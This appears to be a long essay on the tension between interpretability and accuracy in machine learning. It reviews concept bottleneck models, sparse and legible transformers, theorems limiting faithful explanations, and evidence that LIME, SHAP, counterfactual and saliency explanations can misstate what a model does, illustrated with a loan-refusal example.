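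Koh and colleagues' 2020 concept bottleneck model puts such a formula inside the system. A neural network scores an image on each of a list of named concepts, and a second, simpler model calculates the answer from those scores alone. For a spot on the lung, the network might score "irregular edge" at 0.9 and "contains calcium" at 0.1, and the second model might add points for the edge and subtract them for the calcium. A doctor who can see that the edge is smooth can change 0.9 to 0 and get a new answer. The network that scored the edge is still opaque, so the doctor can follow only the calculation from the scores to the answer.

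How much accuracy the model loses depends on the list of concepts. Ten yes-or-no concepts allow at most 1,024 different descriptions of an image. Two scans with the same description must get the same answer, even if an experienced radiologist could tell them apart. A longer list reduces the loss, but people have to label the training images for every concept on it, and experts may notice things that have no name.

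Because the scores are decimals, they can carry information through the bottleneck beyond the concepts they are named after. Suppose the two stages train together, and the network learns that scans from one hospital's machine come from sicker patients. It could give the edges in those scans 0.83 instead of 0.81. A doctor would read both scores as "probably irregular", but the second stage could treat them differently. Researchers call this leakage. It recovers some of the lost accuracy but makes the stated reason unfaithful, because the answer now depends partly on which machine took the scan.

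A developer can check for leakage by rounding every score to yes or no and seeing whether accuracy falls. The check is imperfect because a score of 0.6 may also reflect real uncertainty about the edge, which rounding removes too. But if a concept bottleneck model matches an opaque network's accuracy only with unrounded scores, the match isn't yet evidence that a model can be readable without losing accuracy.

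### Language models

Rudin groups language with images as a problem without noise. That seems only partly right, since many sentences could continue in several ways. It probably matters more that developers have enough text for a very complicated model to learn real patterns despite the noise. A scorecard can't draft an email, so researchers have instead tried to build language models of the usual kind with parts that a person can read.

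Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by removing connections from transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer has a huge number of weights, which set how strongly one part of the network affects another, and in an ordinary, "dense" transformer nearly all of them are nonzero. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

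They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether text that began with a double quotation mark should end with a double or a single one. For each task they searched for the smallest set of parts in the network, or circuit, that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. One part detects that a quotation has opened, another records which kind of mark opened it, and a later part copies that record to the end.

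The researchers also used their explanation of how a model works to predict its mistakes. They found that one model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so a very long list should dilute the average and cause an error. It did, and the same method caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a plausible description would be, because the prediction could have failed.

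According to Gao and colleagues, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. A developer with a fixed budget who chose a sparse model would therefore get roughly the ability of a dense model built with 0.1% to 1% of the money. Better training methods might narrow the gap, but the researchers don't expect it to close, because modern chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers.

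Even so, people can read only part of the model. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured the readable share more systematically. They switched off one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. One weight, for example, mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted". They then tested each rule on text that the rule-writing model had not seen.

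Counting only nonzero weights, 15% of those in OpenAI's sparse model had a rule that held up reliably across ten fresh samples of text. The figure was 9.6% in a second sparse model, trained on simple stories, compared with 1.5% in its dense counterpart and 0.4% in another small dense model. A looser test, on a single fresh sample, gave 35% and 17% for the sparse models. The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31%, which matches neither test, so the share is best treated as approximate. Both tests set a modest standard, because a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight contributes.

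*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports a method that takes much less computation. Oskin's model has 125 million parameters and replaces many of its internal signals with switches that take values between 0 and 1. The network combines pairs of switches into statements such as "A and B" or "A and not B". Oskin calls a switch legible if it is usually close to 0 or 1 and changes with the text. When he trained only for values near 0 or 1, most of the switches in the feed-forward layers, where the network combines these signals, got stuck at one end, and just 2% were legible. After he corrected this, 78% were legible, along with half of those in the attention layers, which move information between words. The model did about as well as a conventional one of the same size.

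Gao and colleagues' method seems to need at least a hundred times the resources, while Oskin's seems to need nothing extra. But Gao and colleagues can sometimes trace a whole calculation from input to output, whereas a legible switch in Oskin's sense gives only a clear yes or no, and we may not know what that yes or no means. Oskin could directly match the output of fewer than 39% of the feed-forward units to a nameable category of words, though a further decoding step raised this to 65%. The units he could not name tended to carry the more abstract concepts, which the model spread over many units.

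The best explanations are still impressive. When a version of the model continued "The cat is much bigger" with "than", about 15 components accounted for the choice, several of which respond to comparative words. In a conventional model, the same prediction involved about 1,200. After "They will never", however, the explanation again included hundreds of components. These results come from a single author, with one training run per setting. The model is also weak, and correctly predicted the last word of a test passage only 23% of the time. Matching a conventional model at that level doesn't show that a much more capable one could be made interpretable without losing accuracy.

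### What this leaves of the conflict

The fourth step of Rudin's argument, that an interpretable model can usually be about as accurate as a black box, holds up well for the decisions she cares most about. Credit, bail and many clinical scores use noisy tabular data, where a developer should expect an interpretable model to be nearly as accurate. There are exceptions, so someone has to build both models and compare them on new cases. For scans and photographs, interpretability often does reduce accuracy, and a concept bottleneck is safe to rely on only after someone has checked it for leakage.

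Developers of language models don't yet have this choice. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, 1,400 times as many as Oskin's model. Gao and colleagues hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, but they have had trouble keeping models readable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights. They call it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model with their method. Their experiments also don't test the work people now use frontier models for, such as long chains of reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, more efficient sparse training wouldn't help, because the circuits would still be too complicated for anyone to read.

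## Whether a short explanation can be completely faithful

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that an explanation much simpler than a model must disagree with it on at least one input. A developer who can't make a large language model readable therefore can't substitute a much simpler description that is also exact. The result is close to a definition, because the paper measures a model by the shortest program that does the same job, and a shorter explanation that always agreed with the model would itself be a shorter program for that job. Rudin's first step was an informal version of this argument, that a description matching the model in every case could replace it.

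Rao's theorem leaves open the option Rudin recommends, using a simpler model. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, argue that for some tasks no simple model performs well enough. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold: the environment is complex, the AI performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. Earlier impossibility results covered particular methods, such as feature attribution, but this one covers explanations of any kind.

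### The four conditions

The environment consists of the questions a system meets and the right answers to them. Suzuki and Wang measure its complexity as Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of 10,000 ones in a row, which a one-line loop can print. A short program can also generate the digits of π, although they look random. For most strings, the program has to contain more or less the whole string, and fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

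Suzuki and Wang use a version in which the program is given the question and has to supply only the rest of the information in the answer. If a customer asks a bank's chatbot to repeat her message, the right answer adds almost nothing to the question, however long the message is. If she asks for the phone numbers of the bank's 300 branches, the answer contains 3,000 digits. If the digits follow no pattern, they add about 10,000 bits that no short program could produce from her question. The complexity of the environment is the number of bits a right answer adds to its question, averaged over all questions and right answers.

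Suzuki and Wang measure performance by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A model that gave it a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely answers. The base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3, so the model has three bits of uncertainty. Lower is better, and a model that was certain of the right answer would have zero bits. Developers often quote perplexity per word or word fragment, but Suzuki and Wang calculate it for the whole answer.

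Under their definition, an explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate, to any desired precision, the probability of every possible answer. A weaker definition that required only that different models get different explanations would count a serial number as a completely faithful explanation.

Interpretability has no agreed mathematical definition, so Suzuki and Wang use shortness instead. A short explanation may still be baffling, but nobody can follow one that is long enough, so proving that no short explanation exists is enough to show that no interpretable one does. A published model's weights and code are a complete explanation of it, but seven billion weights at eight bits each come to 56 billion bits. By Suzuki and Wang's figures, someone reading day and night would get through about four billion bits a year, so the weights would take about 14 years.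 A very repetitive long explanation, such as "01" repeated a million times, might be easy to follow, but a short loop could replace it, so a short explanation would also exist.

### Why the inequality holds

Leaving out some small terms, the theorem is:

E[−log₂ Q(y | x)] + E[length of e] ≥ E[C(y | x)]

E stands for an average, x is the question and y the right answer. Q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that answer, and e is a complete explanation of how the model behaves on that question, with its length in bits. C(y | x) is the complexity of the answer given the question. The argument has four steps:

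1. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the probability of every possible answer.
2. They can then give likely answers short codes and unlikely ones long codes, so that the right answer's code takes about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits.
3. The explanation, this code and a fixed decoding routine together make a program that turns the question into the right answer.
4. No such program can be shorter than C(y | x), because C(y | x) is the length of the shortest one.

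The published proof takes the same route. Its second step uses Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, a standard method that lays the possible answers end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as wide as its probability. The code for an answer is a binary fraction that falls inside its stretch, and a wide stretch needs only a few digits. Suzuki and Wang's codes can be up to four digits longer than the ideal, since a computer can only approximate the probabilities. The full inequality also adds about twice the logarithm of the explanation's length to the left-hand side, because the decoder must be able to find where the explanation stops and the code begins.

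The central step was already known. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* lists it among the basic properties of Kolmogorov complexity: a string's complexity is at most −log₂ of its probability plus the complexity of the probability distribution, up to a constant. Suzuki and Wang apply this to an AI model, replacing the complexity of the distribution with the length of the explanation.

In the phone number example, suppose the chatbot's model has learned most of the numbers and is left with 2,000 bits of uncertainty, roughly what it would have if it gave each correct digit a 63% chance. The right answer carries 10,000 bits, so the explanation has to supply the other 8,000. At seven bits per character, the figure for plain English text, this is about 1,140 characters. (The logarithmic term reduces it by about 26 bits, or four characters.) This is intuitive, because if someone could work out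 the model's probabilities from the explanation alone, the explanation would have to contain most of the phone numbers.

### How far the result reaches

Now suppose the right answer is a record of 10,000 coin tosses. Its complexity is again about 10,000 bits, but even a perfect model has 10,000 bits of uncertainty, so the difference is zero. "Each toss is heads with probability one half" is a complete explanation of that model. Complexity that comes from chance therefore doesn't lengthen the explanation, which grows only with what the model has learned about the answer.

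This restriction is serious because, as Grünwald and Vitányi explain, the complexity of an answer on average roughly equals a perfect model's uncertainty. These two quantities could nearly cancel, leaving no limit on the explanation. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge the problem and reply with an extreme case, an environment with one question whose only right answer is a fixed random string. A perfect model has no uncertainty about the string, yet a complete explanation must contain all of it. The phone list is a more ordinary example. The theorem may well matter for chatbots, since they store many facts, but loan defaults are noisy and so more like the coin.

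Suzuki and Wang also show that predicting a complicated world doesn't always require a complicated model. They start with a simple rule for the probabilities and move a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another that is very complex. An exact description of the new rule can be made arbitrarily long, but the old rule still predicts almost as well. This is why they measure the complexity of individual answers instead of the rule behind them. Their result also agrees with the evidence that a large set of nearly equally accurate models often includes a simple one.

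The inequality puts no useful limit on an explanation of the model's decision to refuse the woman a car loan, because an answer can't be much more complex than it is long, and a yes or a no is one bit. "This model refuses this applicant" is a complete explanation on Suzuki and Wang's definition, since it gives the probability of both answers (refusal 100%, approval 0%). That explanation is short and completely faithful, but it is no use to her because she wanted to know why the model refused her, and the definition covers only what the model does.

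A partial reply is to count the model's internal values as part of its output, so that the explanation has to reproduce those as well. This could make the explanation very long for a language model, but it might not for a random forest. A hundred trees cast a hundred yes-or-no votes, which take at most 100 bits, or about 15 characters, though a list of those votes would still not give a reason for the result.

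A lender could also ask for one explanation that covers every applicant. The theorem applies here too, if one treats a million decisions as a single long answer. The explanation must be about as long as the shortest program that reproduces all the decisions. That program could be very long for a neural network, but this point mostly repeats Rao's result and does not explain why the lender needs a neural network.

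For longer texts the limit is real but modest, because the explanation never has to be much longer than the answer. At the reading speed Suzuki and Wang quote, 238 words a minute with 4.6 characters to a word, a person could read the 1,140 characters in the phone number example in about a minute. Their figure of 56 billion bits is the size of a model's weights, and the inequality doesn't require an explanation anywhere near that long for an answer of a few pages. It could require a very long one for a book, or perhaps for a detailed image.

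The constant in the full inequality weakens the result further for short texts. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and switching languages can change it by a fixed amount. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore call the theory "inherently asymptotic", meaning that it is informative about strings as they get longer, and much less so about any particular short one. In Suzuki and Wang's proof, the constant includes three times the length of the program that interprets explanations. If the explanations are in ordinary English, this program has to interpret English, and the programs that do that well today are language models with billions of weights. The constant could easily exceed the 8,000 bits in the example. A compact formal notation would make the constant far smaller, but far fewer people could read the explanations.

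Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real task either, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. A compression program can show that an answer contains at most a certain number of bits, but applying the theorem requires knowing that it contains at least that many. Suzuki and Wang accept that measuring the complexity of a real environment is practically impossible. They instead hypothesize that no short program writes good text, because nobody managed to generate good text before large language models. That seems reasonable for chatbots, but it is an empirical assumption that the theorem doesn't prove.

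Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their theorem covers only complete faithfulness and ignores how long a program takes to run. Running time matters because a short explanation might be useless if working out its consequences took a century. They don't discuss yes-or-no decisions or short answers, although their definition of AI is broad enough to include a loan model.

### Whether governance should assume incomplete explanations

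Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume explanations are always incomplete. This is sensible advice for a chatbot, though the number of weights was already a good reason for it. But "always" is too strong, because the car lender's scorecard is a complete explanation of itself and fits in a paragraph. Suzuki and Wang agree that the conflict between explanation and accuracy disappears wherever a short program gives the right answers, and for many credit and bail decisions a short program does about as well as any alternative.

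They also blur the distinction between incomplete and false explanations, which matters to anyone who is refused a loan. In one place they advise regulators to assume that explanations "will continue to be unfaithful". But an incomplete explanation can be true. For example, a lender could truthfully tell an applicant that she would have got her loan if her debt payments had been $200 a month lower. The theorem doesn't limit how accurate a partial explanation can be, so it doesn't excuse a lender that gives false reasons.

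Rao's advice is easier to put into practice. He argues that regulators cannot combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error in those explanations. They can limit how complex models may be, accept some error, or give up on understandable explanations. Whichever they choose, he wants them to state how much error they will tolerate and for what purpose, with stricter limits where the risks are higher. An auditor could then test whether a lender's explanations stay within those limits.

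Rao's theorem shows only that a much simpler explanation goes wrong somewhere, not how much error has to be tolerated. One mistake in ten million cases would satisfy it. Rao also argues that an explanation can be far shorter if it only has to hold for cases close to one applicant. His proof works when those cases are so similar that the model's score barely changes, but then the explanation amounts to "applicants almost identical to you score about 50". For a wider group, he assumes that a short program can return the right score for each part of the group without storing those scores, but he doesn't show how.

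If a regulator allowed errors in up to 2% of explanations, a lender that refused a million applicants could send 20,000 of them a false reason, and they would have no way of telling. Neither theorem rules out a stricter rule that lets a letter leave things out but requires every statement in it to be true of the recipient.

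## How explanations of opaque models misstate what the model did

Whether a lender could follow such a rule depends on how it produces the statements in its letters. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all involve running the model on altered applications, but they differ in how the applications are altered and how the results are interpreted.

### How the three methods work

LIME works in four steps:

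1. The program makes many altered copies of the application, typically 1,000 to 5,000, by changing the inputs at random.
2. It runs the opaque model on every copy.
3. It fits a linear formula with few inputs to the scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.
4. It reports the inputs with the largest coefficients as the important ones.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, call LIME's explanations "interpretable and faithful", but their accuracy depends heavily on how far the altered copies of the input stray from the original. Suppose a model scores everyone with debt payments up to 40% of income at 70 and everyone else at 50, and a woman who wants a car loan is at 45%. If the copies range from 41% to 49%, they all score 50, and LIME gives debt a coefficient of zero. If they are spread evenly from 30% to 60% and weighted equally, the best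 straight line falls by about 0.9 points for each percentage point of debt. She would conclude that cutting her debt payments to 42% of income would raise her score by nearly three points. Her score would actually stay the same until she reached 40%, when it would rise by 20 points. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that random sampling makes the explanation itself uncertain, so a second run may rank the inputs differently.

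SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs. The program starts with a baseline applicant and switches the inputs to the woman's values one at a time, noting how far the score moves at each switch. Because the effect of a switch can depend on which inputs have already changed, it averages over all possible orders:

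φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

φⱼ is the share of input j, and d is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S have the woman's values and the rest have baseline values, and the fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. The baseline can be a single applicant or an average over many.

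Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that only one additive attribution method has a certain set of desirable properties. That method, SHAP, is therefore less arbitrary than many rivals, but the proof doesn't show that the shares it assigns to each feature answer an applicant's question.

With 20 inputs there are more than a million possible sets, so most programs estimate the average. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that SHAP's general-purpose version does this by assuming that the inputs are independent and the model is linear. Both assumptions are a problem for a lender, because debts vary with income and a lender with a linear model would have little need for SHAP. An exact version exists for models built from decision trees. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beware of "Explanations"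 of AI* that when the program has to estimate, two runs on the same application can identify different inputs as important.

A counterfactual explanation, the kind that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed for automated decisions, comes from a search. The developer decides which inputs may change and how to measure the size of a change. The program then looks for the smallest change that turns a refusal into an approval:

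minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = approve

Here x is the original application, x′ is the altered one and f is the model. The advice an applicant gets depends on how the developer measures the distance between x and x′. There is no natural way to decide whether $200 more in monthly income is a smaller change than another year in the same job, so two developers could give the same applicant different advice, both of it true. The lender can check either piece of advice by running the model once, but it can't check a SHAP value that way.

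### Two models that decide alike

Suppose every applicant in a lender's records has either high income and low debt or low income and high debt. Model A approves anyone with a high income. Model B requires both a high income and low debt. The two models make the same decision on every applicant in these records, so testing their accuracy on these records can't distinguish them.

To explain an approval with SHAP, take a baseline applicant with a low income and high debt, whom both models refuse. Count a refusal as 0 and an approval as 1, and switch the inputs to the approved applicant's values in each order:

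| Order of switching | A: income | A: debt | B: income | B: debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Debt, then income | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value (average) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under A, switching to a high income always produces the approval. Under B, neither switch is enough alone, so whichever comes last gets all the credit.

The advice that a counterfactual search produces for refused applicants also differs. Under A, it is to raise their income, and under B, it is to raise their income and cut their debt. If the lender used B but sent out A's advice, an applicant could find a better-paid job, reapply with the same debts and be refused again.

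None of these explanations misstates its own model. A and B disagree about people with a high income and high debt. The records contain no such person, but both SHAP and the counterfactual search run the models on hypothetical ones. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* describes an axiom called implementation invariance, under which two networks must get identical attributions if their outputs are equal for all inputs. A and B have equal outputs only for the applicants in the records, so the axiom allows their attributions to differ. It would be a mistake to treat either explanation as a fact about borrowers, for example by concluding from A's values that debt has nothing to do with repayment.

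Some versions of SHAP avoid imaginary applicants by filling in the values that usually accompany the known ones. Given only a high income, such a version fills in a low debt, and given only a low debt, it fills in a high income. Both models approve the applicant in either case, so income and debt get equal shares of the credit under each model. The two explanations match, but only because SHAP has given debt half the credit for a decision by model A, which doesn't use debt.

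### Accurate models that give different reasons

In a March preprint, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) measured how often this happens with real data. The study trained five kinds of model on each of 24 datasets, which included credit, medical and criminal records. Four were built from decision trees, and the fifth was logistic regression, a linear model. Their average accuracy ranged from 79.2% to 82.7%. The study then compared how SHAP ranked the inputs under each pair of models, using only the 68.3% of test cases on which all five gave the same yes-or-no answer.

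The measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. It fell below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models, but only 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. The inputs at the top of the list are the ones a letter would mention, and at least one of the top three differed in 76.8% of the comparisons.

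On one dataset of census records, two models predicted whether a person has a high income. According to SHAP, for 200 people on whom the models agreed, the tree-based model XGBoost consistently relied most on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied most on education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would have investigated the logistic regression model and perhaps passed XGBoost.

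These figures probably overstate how much equivalent models disagree. Two models can both predict default when one gives a 51% chance and the other 95%, and SHAP normally explains the score, not the yes-or-no prediction. Some of the explanations therefore differed because the models' scores differed. The result also depends partly on the use of SHAP. With LIME, on five of the datasets, the average correlation was 0.658 between tree-based models and 0.580 between tree-based and linear ones, a much smaller gap than with SHAP.

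Thackshanaramana argues that the disagreement comes from differences between model families, not from random differences in training. The main evidence is that two XGBoost models with different random seeds agreed perfectly, while XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.369. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the two XGBoost models were probably identical, and their agreement shows very little. Thackshanaramana also claims to prove that the gap between families persists with any amount of data. However, the proof that two tree-based models end up with the same attributions relies on the models giving the same answers, and that reasoning would apply equally to a tree-based model and a linear one.

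Neural networks don't fit the claim well either. In the study, 34.4% of pairs of neural networks fell below 0.5, compared with 10.0% of tree-based pairs and between 40.1% and 48.8% of pairs from different families. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart traces, found an average correlation of only 0.52 between the attributions of networks trained on the same data with different seeds. This resembles what Breiman saw in his 100 small networks, which had similar errors but gave different pictures of the data.

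A lender that chooses a model for its accuracy also chooses, perhaps without noticing, which reasons its applicants will hear. Thackshanaramana proposes reporting an explanation only when several accurate models agree on it. When the average correlation among four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the average was below 0.5. This filter would suit a researcher who wants to learn about borrowers in general, but it is wrong for a refused applicant, who needs to know if the lender's model lowered her score because of her new job, even if four other models would not have.

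### Explanations that fail a direct test

A harder problem is an explanation that is false of the model it describes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presented a way to catch some of these false explanations without knowing the true one. A saliency map is a feature attribution for images, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. A map that accurately described the network should have changed completely.

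Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, barely changed. The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images, and Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. People found the maps plausible because the pictures did contain a bird or a digit.

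Two simpler methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a baseline to the actual image, gave a mixed result. Randomising the weights scrambled which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it, but the bird's outline stayed visible, so someone judging by eye could have missed the change.

A map can pass this test by responding to the weights and still misdescribe what they do. A method that passes on one network may also do worse on another. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) found that how much the maps changed varied between models, and concluded that developers should test each combination of model and method.

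Another approach is to run several methods on one model and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often seen explanations of the same prediction conflict. One recalled a loan refusal where one method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it counting against the refusal. They then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS records, with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement tended to be worse on German credit records, which have 20 inputs. But for images divided into large patches, LIME and SHAP largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

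Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they would choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know. Disagreement alone doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong, because they can measure different things. A gradient measures how the score responds to a tiny change in an input, while SHAP divides the difference between the score and a baseline among the inputs, so an applicant's income can matter a great deal by one measure and hardly at all by the other.

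For the same reason, agreement doesn't prove that the methods are right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. A lender using such a model would have fewer conflicting explanations to account for, but a gradient and a SHAP value would still measure different things.

The most direct test needs data for which the right attribution is known. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, a benchmark from May 2026, created such data for tables. Each of three artificial datasets had 5,000 cases and 20 inputs, but the rule that determined the answer used only five or six of the inputs. The rest were noise. Katakam trained a neural network on each dataset and compared five methods, including a new one called AGOP-IxG, which dampens directions in which the network's sensitivity is usually small. In this table, the first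 figure in each cell is the rank correlation with the right attribution, and the second is the share of credit that went to noise:

| Method | Linear rule | Nonlinear rule | Rule with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71, 7% | 0.52, 24% | 0.53, 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64, 16% | 0.51, 41% | 0.47, 50% |
| LIME | 0.70, 17% | 0.36, 62% | 0.23, 63% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56, 25% | 0.40, 45% | 0.43, 53% |

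Spreading the credit evenly over all 20 inputs would give 70% or 75% of it to noise. On the harder rules, LIME did only slightly better than that, and SHAP still gave about half the credit to noise. LIME did well on the linear rule, as expected of a method that fits a straight line.

These results call for caution because Katakam designed both the benchmark and the winning method, and because the benchmark judged attributions against the rule that generated the data rather than against what the network did. Katakam had added random errors to the labels, and the networks still matched every training label, so they must have memorised some of those errors and may have used the noise inputs to do it. A method that faithfully reported this would have scored lower. The results are therefore better evidence that attributions are a poor guide to the world than that they are a poor guide to the model.

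Katakam also tested the methods on two real datasets, census incomes and credit card defaults. Katakam removed the inputs that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy fell. The five methods scored within 0.01 of each other. But this tests a ranking averaged over thousands of people, so a method could do well and still get many individual explanations wrong.

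### What an attribution cannot tell an applicant

Better estimation would not solve all these problems. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that a large class of attributions can be useless for some of the questions people most often use them to answer. This result matters even for a single loan decision, unlike the general limit on explanation length.

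The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output over the baseline:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the attribution its function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

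Suppose a model uses only income, its scores average 70 across all applicants, and it scores one woman at 50. Any complete attribution method, meaning one whose attributions add up to the difference between her score and the average, must give her income −20. That number doesn't show whether earning a little more would raise her score. The score could rise or fall with income around her level, and in either case the developer could shape the rest of the curve so that she still scores 50 and the average is still 70.

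Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any number of inputs and any two ways the model might behave near a given case. Someone who has only the attribution and wants to tell the two behaviours apart faces this limit:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the question is whether a model's score rises or falls with income, sensitivity is the chance of recognising a model whose score falls, and specificity is the chance of recognising one whose score rises. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

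The theorem assumes that the input varies over a continuous range around the case, with part of the baseline outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the family of models is flexible enough to behave in any way near the case and to follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models don't.

The limit is a worst case, because sensitivity and specificity here mean the lowest values over all the models in the family, so SHAP may be wrong less than half the time about the networks that developers actually train. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested how well explanation methods predicted whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether changing the input made much difference at all. SHAP and Integrated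 Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

Several questions remain answerable. For a linear model, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. For a sufficiently small change in one input, the gradient gives the right answer. For larger changes, the user can simply run the model many times. If the output can't change too steeply, the chance of detecting that an input matters after n runs is:

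1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is how far the input may move, ε is the smallest effect worth detecting and L is the steepest possible slope. If the slope is at most 1, the input moves by up to 5% and the effect is 1%, five runs of the model give a 92% chance of detecting the effect. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to exceed 90% when ten inputs can change together. A computer can do that many runs quickly for most loan models. The guarantee doesn't cover a random forest, because its score moves in jumps, but a lender can still test any particular change by altering the input and running the model again.

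### Explanations for a stated question

Defenders of post-hoc explanations can accept all this evidence but argue that it mostly concerns people who used a method without saying what they wanted to know. On this view, developers should state the question, choose a method that can answer it and check the answers. Some critics agree. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once someone has defined the task, a direct method can often do it, and Martens and colleagues say that whether an explanation is good depends on who needs it and why.

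The reply is strongest for questions that the lender can answer by running the model again. The woman could ask whether she would have got her loan with $200 a month less in debt payments. She could also ask whether the model would have decided differently if she were a man, although changing only the recorded sex won't reveal whether other inputs act as proxies for sex. The lender doesn't need SHAP to answer either question, and she doesn't have to trust a general claim that attributions are faithful. This doesn't settle whether a true answer could also show that the refusal was wrong.

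Questions about the world are harder to answer by explaining a model. Martens and colleagues distinguish between "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy", and a method that answers the first may badly mislead someone who asks the second. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this happens. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to judge whether a patient's blood pressure is unusually high. SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations can then all treat age as important, although a doctor can't learn anything about the disease from age alone.

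Haufe and colleagues count this as a failure of the methods, because people use attributions to learn about diseases, find faults in models and choose treatments. That seems too harsh when the question is only what the model did, since the model did use age. But they are right that a change that improves a model's output may not help the patient or the borrower. They want researchers to define each problem formally before designing a method for it, and to test the method on data with known correct answers.

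The defenders' reply is weakest for the question refused applicants usually ask, "why?" Someone has to turn that into a more exact question, and the choice can change the answer even when the model is a scorecard that anyone can read. The woman lost 30 points for her debts and 20 for her new job. Her debts account for 60% of the loss if she is compared with an applicant who has neither problem, but all of it if she is compared with one whose only problem is a new job. Both answers are true, but a letter that gives only one, without saying who the comparison is with, leaves her to guess whether her job mattered. A provider can also deliberately make an explanation look innocent, so the provider alone shouldn't choose the question or check the answer.

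## Whether language models describe their own reasoning faithfully

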